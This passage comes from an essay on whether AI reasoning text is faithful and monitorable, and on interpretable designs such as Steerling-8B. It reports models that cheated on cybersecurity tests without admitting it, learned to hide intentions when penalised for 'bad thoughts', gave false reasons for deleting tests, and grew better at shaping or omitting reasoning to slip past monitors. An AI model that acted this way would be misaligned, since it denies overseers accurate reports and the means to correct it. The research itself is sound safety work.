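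They think the problem comes partly from the transformer architecture. A transformer processes information along many routes in parallel, as Haiku does when it adds, but text is a single sequence. A chain of thought can therefore describe one route at best, and may leave out others that also affected the answer. They still see chains of thought as useful for difficult problems and for communication, but want people to verify the text before relying on it as an explanation, for example by altering its steps or patching the activations linked to them.

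Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a chain of thought is faithful only if its steps are sound reasoning, the conclusion depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. The soundness requirement is odd because a model that reasons badly and reports this accurately would count as unfaithful, even though that is the kind of report a safety team needs. The completeness requirement matters more to the argument, though Barez and colleagues allow that a text can omit much of the internal computation and still give enough insight for a particular task.

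Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete texts as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network, so a missing hint doesn't show that the rest is false. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the texts omitted the hint. They then applied other tests to those texts.

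One test replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60%, so the text had affected the answer in those cases. Another test trained the model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed when it answered without any reasoning text. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. These tests show that the model relied on the text or on the content of a step, while the hint test shows that the text left something out. Both can be true of the same text, because the tests measure different things.

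Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. With a hint from a professor, this reached about 0.9 for Google's Gemma model at k = 16. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is due to a lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would reach 0.89 with 16 attempts, and someone who read one text would still miss the hint about seven times out of eight. Also, only 36% of the texts that the automatic judge marked as mentioning the hint did so. The researchers repeated the other two tests on texts containing no words from the hint and got similar results, but this doesn't correct the figure of 0.9.

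Sampling a model repeatedly on the same prompt can produce chains of thought that give different reasons. Two such texts may both be right, because each belongs to a separate run of the model. This differs from the non-uniqueness of LIME and SHAP, whose conflicting explanations are of a single decision.

Their strongest evidence concerns the route by which a hint affects the answer. Let p(question, text) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a certain question and a certain reasoning text. Then

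direct effect = average of p(with hint, original text) − p(without hint, original text)

indirect effect = average of p(without hint, hinted text) − p(without hint, original text),

where the hinted text is what the model wrote when it saw the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and text. If pasting in the hinted text raises this to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points, even though the model can't see the hint.

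For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three models on all three sets of questions, although none of the hinted texts mentioned the hint. The hint had therefore changed the written steps, and those steps had changed the answer. The logic of the earlier tests is weak here because the text did not stay the same. An answer key in the metadata mostly affected the answer directly, while black squares marking the suggested option mostly affected it through the text.

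This refutes the view that such texts are always added after the answer is settled and have no effect on it, but it doesn't show that they accurately report why the model gave the answer. If a model invents an argument for the professor's answer, pasting that argument into a new run may well lead the model to the same answer again, which would make the indirect effect positive. Haiku's 0.8 would probably pass this test too. The indirect effect gives some evidence about whether the arithmetic in a text led to the answer, but explaining why the model favoured that answer still requires knowing about the professor.

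### When the task requires written reasoning

The hints in most of these experiments are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines what happens when hints take work to use. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange that contained a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and a colleague's remark that adding 4 to the riddle's solution gives the target answer. They paired the clues with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

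They measured a clue's difficulty by how often a model could solve it without writing any reasoning, and classed it as requiring a chain of thought if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. They examined 21,272 responses to such clues from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. Only three plausibly omitted both the main steps of the model's reasoning about the clue and any mention that it was using one.

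This result strongly supports the working-memory argument, but it depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR imagines a model that is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23. This counts as faithful in the relaxed sense because the steps are visible, even though the model lies about where they came from. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, even difficult clues didn't make the model reliably faithful. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them otherwise.

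The visible steps are enough for some purposes. A developer who sees a model working out how to disable a monitor doesn't need an accurate account of where the idea came from. METR also found that an automated reader could usually detect that a model had used a clue, even when the model didn't acknowledge it.

A model doesn't need written reasoning to show the biases that worried Rudin, such as preferring applicants from the north of a city or treating a defendant's race as a reason to refuse bail. These influences are as simple as a professor's opinion, which all of METR's models could use without writing any reasoning. Reasoning text is therefore least dependable for the simple biases at the centre of the original dispute about courts and lenders, and more dependable for long plans that a model can't carry out without writing down the steps.

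## Monitoring reasoning text without complete faithfulness

Many safety researchers accept that a chain of thought is incomplete and sometimes false. They argue that a monitor needs a signal that something is wrong, not an explanation of how the model works. A bank can freeze a stolen card because of an odd purchase without knowing how the thief got the card. If a model writes "Let's hack" before it tampers with a test, a monitor can flag the transcript even if the text leaves out other things.

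*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete alternative to faithfulness. It has a language model rate each reasoning text for legibility, meaning how easily a reader can follow it, and coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. These ratings are easy to collect, but a fluent rationalisation could score well on both. A more direct test is to see whether a monitor catches the behaviour it is meant to detect.

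### Monitorable by whom, and compared with what?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to work out what it is doing and whether that is what they intended. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that researchers can test. Under this definition, a behaviour is monitorable for a given kind of monitor if the monitor detects it more accurately than some baseline on new cases. A claim about monitorability therefore has to name the monitor, the behaviour and the baseline.

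The simplest baseline is to give the most common answer every time. If 95% of transcripts are harmless, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. A tougher baseline is a monitor that is given only the model's actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls the improvement over that baseline "uplift" and argues that it is the reason to keep chains of thought monitorable.

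Unfaithful reasoning text can still make a behaviour monitorable. Suppose a coding agent can't get a program to pass its tests and writes that it will delete the tests because they are out of date. The tests are fine, and the agent is about to delete them because its training rewarded programs that pass. The stated reason is false, but a monitor that reads the text can stop the deletion.

A faithful text can also fail to make a behaviour monitorable. Suppose an agent truthfully writes that it will copy a customer database to a particular server to test a new feature. Company policy forbids using that server, but the monitor has no list of approved servers, so it does not flag the plan. With the list, it could catch the violation from the same text.

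The reply works less well when the monitor has to detect a reason. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes monitoring for outcomes, such as a harmful action, from monitoring for the steps a model took and the influences on its answer. If a lender wants to know whether an applicant's postcode influenced a refusal, a monitor can't detect that influence from a text that cites only income. Monitoring then works only if the text is faithful at least about the postcode, and the hint experiments showed how often models omit such influences.

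### Why a useful signal might exist

Korbak and colleagues give the main argument for expecting a useful signal from reasoning text. Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless but usually don't grade its chain of thought, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answers, including an intention to misbehave.

The argument then depends on two conditions. The first is that models need written reasoning as working memory for hard tasks. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably take too much planning to do without it. The second is that people can read the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues say is true by default because models learn to write from human language.

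Even then, the incriminating part of a plan may not appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

The other condition is that models tend to reason openly even when a task doesn't require it. When models misbehave, their reasoning text often reveals it. For example, one model that had followed malicious instructions on a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had instructed it to. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from this tendency and how much comes from tasks that require models to reason in text. The difference matters because the tendency can change while the model's abilities stay the same.

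AISI has already found the tendency to be unreliable. It tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five cheated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chains of thought. When they did consider whether an action counted as cheating, that didn't stop them from taking it.

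Korbak and colleagues warn that both conditions are fragile. Longer reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could make the text drift from readable English. Developers could affect the text directly by grading it, or indirectly by training the answers, since the same weights produce both. New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They also warn against a "false sense of safety", because a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe when it can do harmful reasoning in its activations.

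### How to score a monitor

Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced what has become a common way to measure this. A model performs a task, and a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers compare the monitor's answers with the truth and calculate

g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate).

The true positive rate is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two rates.

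To see why they multiply the two rates, take 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a violation:

| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 1 | 95% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Catches 80% of violations and clears 90% of the rest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 89.5% | 0.72 |

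Only the monitor in the last row is useful. It has lower accuracy than the monitor that never flags anything, but a higher product.

In tests that add a hint to the prompt, some answers that match the hint would have matched it anyway. A monitor shouldn't be penalized for failing to find the hint's influence in those cases, so Guan and colleagues adjust the true positive rate to allow for them.

The score weights the two kinds of error equally. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and clears half of the harmless cases scores 0.45, and so does one that catches half of the violations and clears 90% of the harmless cases. A developer worried about a catastrophe would probably prefer the first.

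The score also doesn't depend on how common violations are. If only one transcript in 1,000 contains a violation, the monitor in the last row of the table will raise about 125 false alarms for every real one. That may be too many for people to review. Korbak and colleagues point out that that many false alarms can be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again, which uses few resources.

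OpenAI reports that on these tests, monitoring only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitoring the chain of thought, and that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. It describes most frontier reasoning models of the time as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had found that a monitor that could read the reasoning caught models exploiting flaws in their tests when a monitor that saw only actions did not. It gives the example of an agent that plants a bug in 10,000 lines of new code, which may be very hard to find in the code but easy to detect if the agent writes about planting it.

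### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

If a monitor can work without a faithful text, its success doesn't prove that the text is faithful. Li and colleagues use two case studies to argue that a faithful text doesn't prove that a monitor will succeed either, and that researchers need separate evidence for each claim.

In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, and replaced each activation's value along that direction with an average. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the content of the written reasoning is connected to the computation behind the verdict.

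They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and asked it to judge whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was right 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across this model and two larger ones, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human reviewers with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

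One of the jury's mistakes involved a program that joins two copies of a piece of text. The model wrote that null characters inside the text would make the program reserve too little space and write past the end of it. But the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copies fit. Both human reviewers rejected the model's argument, but the jury accepted it. Even if the model's written reasoning had been perfectly faithful, the jury would have failed as a monitor here because it couldn't detect that the reasoning was wrong.

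The second case study used hints from an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished answers that the hint had changed from those it hadn't, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning text may have contributed nothing.

Neither case fully separates the two properties. In the first, the evidence for faithfulness is limited, and judging a security analysis is different from catching a model that misbehaves. In the second, nobody knows whether the text was faithful. Li and colleagues' logical point still stands, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who trained small models to reason more briefly, provide stronger experimental support for it.

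In 11 of their 15 comparisons, this training made the reasoning text significantly less faithful, as measured by how well the text helped predict the model's answers to similar questions. Yet a monitor that read only the text could usually still detect when a user's views or a suggestion about colleagues' opinions had changed an answer. A model may need only a sentence to report that it followed a suggestion, even if explaining a diagnosis would take thousands of words. Monitorability fell mainly when the training had shortened the text very heavily. Much of the loss in measured faithfulness came from models answering the same question less consistently, which no explanation could have made up for.

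Davies and Bearman nevertheless include faithfulness in a chain of five conditions for monitoring. The text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable, it must match the model's computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and monitoring the text must improve on monitoring actions alone. The third condition, faithfulness, is too strict for the coding agent that gave a false reason for deleting tests, but it is reasonable for the lender, who needs to know the actual reason. The fifth condition can fail even when the other four hold.

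### When the reasoning text makes a monitor worse

In a simulation run by AISI, seeing a model's reasoning text seems to have made a monitor worse at catching violations. The monitor was GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in November 2026, and it reviewed records in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning text.

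We would expect this from the false-reassurance objection. A convincing account of an action could persuade a monitor to overlook something it would have flagged from the action alone. Similarly, the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study trusted a biased bail model after reading a reassuring explanation of it.

The comparison has serious limits. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra includes the result but not the number of records involved or the reason the monitor did worse. The violations took place in a simulation. Both models came from the same company, and AISI warns that related models may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning texts only with OpenAI's models, so the institute couldn't check whether another company's model would have done better. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder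 to compare.

The two percentages also exclude false alarms. The reasoning text may have made the monitor more cautious about flagging any record, including harmless ones, which could explain some of the increase. But false alarms would have to fall a lot to make up for the missed violations. With the reasoning text, the true positive rate was 0.49, so g-mean² could not exceed 0.49 even with no false alarms. With actions alone, the true positive rate was 0.81, so g-mean² would have been above 0.49 unless the monitor wrongly flagged about 40% or more of the harmless records.

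Other tests of the same monitored model gave the opposite result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a range of tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor and nobody had tried to make the monitored model evade monitoring. On average, the monitor did substantially better when it could read the reasoning, with or without the actions, than when it saw only actions. OpenAI argues that actions are especially poor evidence of deliberate underperformance, because a model that fails a test on purpose can look just like one that can't pass it.

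The monitor and the tasks differed from those in AISI's simulation, so the two results don't contradict each other. An average over many tests can hide a setting in which the reasoning text does harm. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* also describes research in which monitoring could falter when the reasoning was the main clue that something was wrong.

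A developer can run both monitors, one on the actions alone and the other on the actions and reasoning together, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. It will then miss only the violations that both monitors miss, which could be at most 19% in AISI's simulation, but it will get more false alarms. One advantage of treating the reasoning text as a signal is that developers can keep the evidence from actions separate from reasoning that might explain it away.

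### Models need written reasoning less

AISI has measured how hard a task has to be before the working-memory argument applies to it. Its researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, puts the threshold at about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

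*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a broadly similar, independent estimate from a wider set of tasks. It estimates that the model completes half of tasks of a length that is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The model solved too many of the tasks for a precise estimate, and one calculation that excluded tests with no variation in performance gave only 9.2 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

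These times describe how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model spends on them. A model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without written reasoning can't necessarily plan a cyberattack that way, and an operation that takes a skilled person days still seems likely to require written reasoning. But the range of tasks the argument covers has shrunk quickly, and the argument stops applying to the simpler kinds of misbehaviour first.

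OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar change. At most lengths, its reasoning text was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and a monitor that saw everything also did worse. A monitor that saw only actions did better than it had with Sol. Most of the decline in the reasoning text's monitorability came from Astra writing less, so the text often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. The gap between the two models narrowed for longer texts.

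A smaller part of the decline remained when OpenAI compared texts of similar length. In a test about health questions, for example, a patient's stated opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them without relying on that opinion. The wrong-reasons objection applies here too. On the same test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which helps explain why monitoring outputs became easier.

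Some evidence still favours the working-memory argument. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra could conceal the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. If that is right, a task that requires written reasoning still leaves something for a monitor to find. OpenAI also says that the model violated security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in alignment tests overall, but those results don't measure whether a monitor would notice a violation.

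### Control over the text

A chain of thought is also less trustworthy if the model can shape it at will. Researchers test this by giving a model a problem and telling it how to reason, for example using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. OpenAI calls the ability to comply "controllability". Controllability looked like a minor concern in March 2026. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports success rates between 0.1% and about 15.4% for 13 models from several developers.

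Six months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The figures were 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compares texts of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. In AISI's tests, too, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when instructed to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

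Following an instruction about lowercase letters doesn't show that a model would hide its plans. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the kind of instruction and on what the monitor had to detect.

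OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces these changes to different stages of development. Models that predict ordinary text better after initial training can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes increase this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, monitorability declines partly because models become more capable, and developers can't prevent this just by leaving the reasoning text ungraded.

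Looped architectures could speed up the decline. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can carry out more sequential steps before it writes anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of extra loops in small open models. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, though OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this.

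Other developers report the same trend. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability as "more challenging compared to past models", although the company still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. They also note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

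### The effect of training on the text

The most direct threat to monitoring is training a model not to write suspicious things. In 2025 OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model during training, and the monitor worked well. The Decoder reports that when the researchers penalised the model for "bad thoughts", it quickly learned to conceal its intentions and kept misbehaving. A developer who saw only the cleaner text might have thought the training had made the model safer.

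Smaller amounts of pressure may do less damage. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results also suggest that moderate pressure to write less does limited harm, at least in small models.

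Rewards for the final result can also affect the reasoning text, so avoiding such grading isn't sufficient. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitorability declines when the reward doesn't match what the developer wants. This is a problem for monitoring because a badly chosen reward is also one of the main reasons a model might learn to misbehave.

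Training could perhaps make chains of thought more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a way to do this without using a monitor's verdicts as feedback, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. According to the paper, no training objective can guarantee monitorability. A model might learn to write text that looks easy to monitor and still be able to conceal some of its reasoning.

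## Language models built to be interpretable

Rudin's remedy for the faults of post-hoc explanations is to build models that people can read. Her evidence that such models lose little accuracy comes mostly from tabular data, and nobody can replace a language model with a short list of rules. But developers can train a language model so that part of it is easier to read. For example, Guide Labs added a layer of labelled concepts just before the output of Steerling-8B (August 2026), and OpenAI researchers removed almost all of a network's connections in 2025.

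### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose values stand for named concepts and through which the prediction must pass. For example, a lender's model could score an applicant's income, savings and payment record, then approve or refuse the loan from those three scores alone. If the second step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each score contributed. Training such a model requires examples labelled with the right concepts as well as the right answers.

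A strict bottleneck discards everything the named concepts don't cover. Nobody can list every concept a language model needs, so designers often add an unlabelled channel alongside the labelled one, as in Steerling-8B. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes these hybrids as trading some of the match between explanation and computation for better performance.

### How Steerling-8B splits up a score

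In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs sells interpretable models and offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability requires little sacrifice. It has also released the model, so others can test it.

The company first built a list of concepts. A language model wrote tags for 44 million short passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags, and the language model named the groups. After merging near-duplicates and adding some shorter lists, the researchers had 33,732 labels. About 33,600 of them describe subject matter, 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and 8 concern AI alignment. A classifier then used these labels to annotate the training text.

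To check the names, the researchers gave people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. So the names usually fit the text they came from, but this doesn't show what the concepts do inside Steerling.

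Steerling is an ordinary transformer followed by the concept layer. The transformer produces an activation h, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the concept layer splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum over the labelled concepts. Each concept i has a learned direction K_i and a strength k_i between 0 and 1, and contributes k_i·K_i to the sum. The second part, û, is a similar sum over about 101,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts at a time.

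The last step turns the activation into a logit for each possible next word y by multiplying it by that word's weights, W_y. This step is linear, so the logit splits in the same way:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the model is writing a recipe and the next word might be "butter". The concept "cooking" has a strength of 0.9 and would add 2 to the logit for "butter" at full strength, so it adds 1.8. "Dairy products" has a strength of 0.4 and would add 3, so it adds 1.2. If the unlabelled concepts add 2.0 and the residual adds 0.6, the logit is 1.8 + 1.2 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 5.6. Setting "dairy products" to zero and leaving everything else fixed would lower the logit by exactly 1.2. This figure follows from the model's own arithmetic, whereas LIME could only estimate it.

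Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each logit comes from concepts. They add the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled totals, then divide by the combined size of all three totals. In the example, this is 5.0/5.6, or 89%. Steerling's average was 88% before instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, and 89% afterwards.

This measure doesn't separate labelled concepts from unlabelled ones. The labelled concepts supply 54% of the logit for "butter", but the score would still be 89% if unlabelled concepts had supplied almost all of that 54% instead. After training, someone would have to work out what the unlabelled concepts mean, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

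### Conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of question, if it meets five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone changes those variables.
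- **Validity:** the changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
- **Interpretation:** the description of each variable is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

These conditions require much more than output agreement. The lender's surrogate would fail the nativeness condition because its income rule played no part in the decisions. It would also fail the agreement condition as soon as someone changed a postcode.

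Steerling meets the agreement condition exactly for changes made in the concept layer, but its nativeness is less clear. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to h, and the last step receives the same activation as it would without a concept layer. Even with randomly chosen concepts, the residual would make up the difference and the output would be the same. The adjusted replacement model behind Anthropic's attribution graphs matched its original for a similar reason. An exact sum is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter, and coverage is more informative.

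Unlike a replacement model, Steerling has a concept layer that its developers trained together with the transformer. They randomly deleted part of the residual during training, which pushed the model to rely on its concepts. They also trained a smaller version with no residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, levelled off at around 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual, so they kept the residual.

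Steerling has an advantage on validity because it is a diffusion model, trained to fill in masked words. Masking a word to test whether it mattered therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on, while LIME's deletions often produce input unlike a model's training data. But Steerling scores its input words with Integrated Gradients, which also uses blends of the mask and the real word that never occur in training. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that Integrated Gradients can fail on "what if" questions still applies.

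The guarantee is also deliberately narrow. Madsen and colleagues say it covers specified questions, and they don't claim that people can understand the entire model. The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters, and most of the rest belong to an ordinary transformer.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage happens when a concept carries information that its label doesn't cover. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender. Similarly, a lender's model could have an "income" concept that is slightly stronger for applicants from the north of the city. The explanation might attribute 1.2 points of an applicant's score to income, and removing the concept would lower the score by exactly 1.2, but part of that 1.2 would be due to the postcode. The wrong-reasons objection therefore applies even though the arithmetic is correct. An auditor who found no "postcode" concept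 might also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use postcodes.

Leakage arises because training rewards good predictions, and extra information in a concept's strength can improve them. Guide Labs' main defence was to replace the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels during training. It did this every time at first, then about half the time, and finally phased it out because no correct labels are available when people use the model. Leakage was therefore possible in the last stages of training.

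The published measures might not reveal this. In one, a language model rates how well the words a concept promotes fit the concept's name, and Steerling averaged 3.8 out of 5. This rating can expose a bad name but could miss extra information carried by small differences in strength. Another measures only linear overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, and it rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction tuning.

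A concept's direction can affect words unrelated to the concept's name. In one experiment, subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" made the model more likely to produce words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers fixed this by lowering the logits of only the words that the concept promotes.

### Do the objections return inside the transformer?

The concept layer comes after most of the transformer's computation. Suppose Steerling answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The explanation might list concepts for Texas and state capitals whether the model had reasoned in two steps or memorised the answer. A loan applicant who saw a contribution from "creditworthiness" couldn't tell whether her income or her postcode had activated that concept. Researchers would still need circuits or attribution graphs to find out,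 and all the earlier objections would apply to those.

Guide Labs' steering experiments suggest that the rest of the transformer doesn't always use concepts the same way the concept layer does. To steer the model towards a concept, the researchers add that concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers. In the first trained version, roughly a third of concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added their directions. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such additions in training.

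The researchers then trained the model to respond to directions added to steer it toward a chosen concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for how clearly the text expressed the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the average score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The exact arithmetic doesn't cover this kind of steering, because the added direction passes through further layers before the final sum.

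Steerling's design partly addresses the non-uniqueness objection. Its labels are fixed before training, so explanations from two training runs would use the same vocabulary. But a different way of grouping the tags would have produced different labels. Steerling also has 33,732 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions can't all be independent, and different combinations of concepts can produce the same activation.

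The insensitivity objection also partly applies. Nearly all the labels describe a text's topic, so a dishonest answer about medicine would probably activate much the same medical concepts as an honest one. The explanation might look equally reasonable for both.

### What interpretability cost Steerling-8B

To estimate how the concept layer affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without it and measured how loss fell as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) increased. For ordinary next-word models, the lowest loss at each level of compute C was roughly proportional to C^−0.060 without the concept layer and C^−0.070 with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. They describe the change as a small, fixed offset in the exponents rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

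In these figures, models with a concept layer improve faster as they grow, but the researchers warn that this is partly an artefact. The concept layer makes up about 89% of their smallest model and holds it back, so larger models seem to catch up quickly.

They say the result holds across three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for these comparisons run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Steerling used far more, 7.6 × 10²², but they did not train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without a concept layer. Extrapolating from the smaller models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and its actual loss was 2.72. This prediction is fairly good, but it tests the trend in loss for interpretable models, not the difference in loss between them and ordinary ones.

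The other evidence compares Steerling with open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on two different sets of benchmarks:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
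| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling's average is about 10% below the other models' average before instruction tuning. After instruction tuning, it is about 26% below. Neither figure measures how much interpretability lowers performance, because the models also differ in training data, methods and compute. Some of the gap may be due to Steerling's smaller budget.

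All these models are far behind frontier models. Steerling solved 44% of a set of grade-school maths problems before instruction tuning, whereas GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder ones without written reasoning. Steerling's training also stopped at instruction tuning. Frontier reasoning models go through extensive reinforcement learning, which might create new pressure to encode hidden information in a model's concepts.

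Madsen and colleagues think their results suggest that a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible. They calculate that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of such a model, but this assumes that the number of concepts stays the same, and they hope to increase it to millions. The results so far make a large penalty at the output layer less likely, but they don't show that a frontier model's concepts would keep their meaning.

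### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the computation itself simpler. After each training step, their algorithm kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer weights as training went on, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

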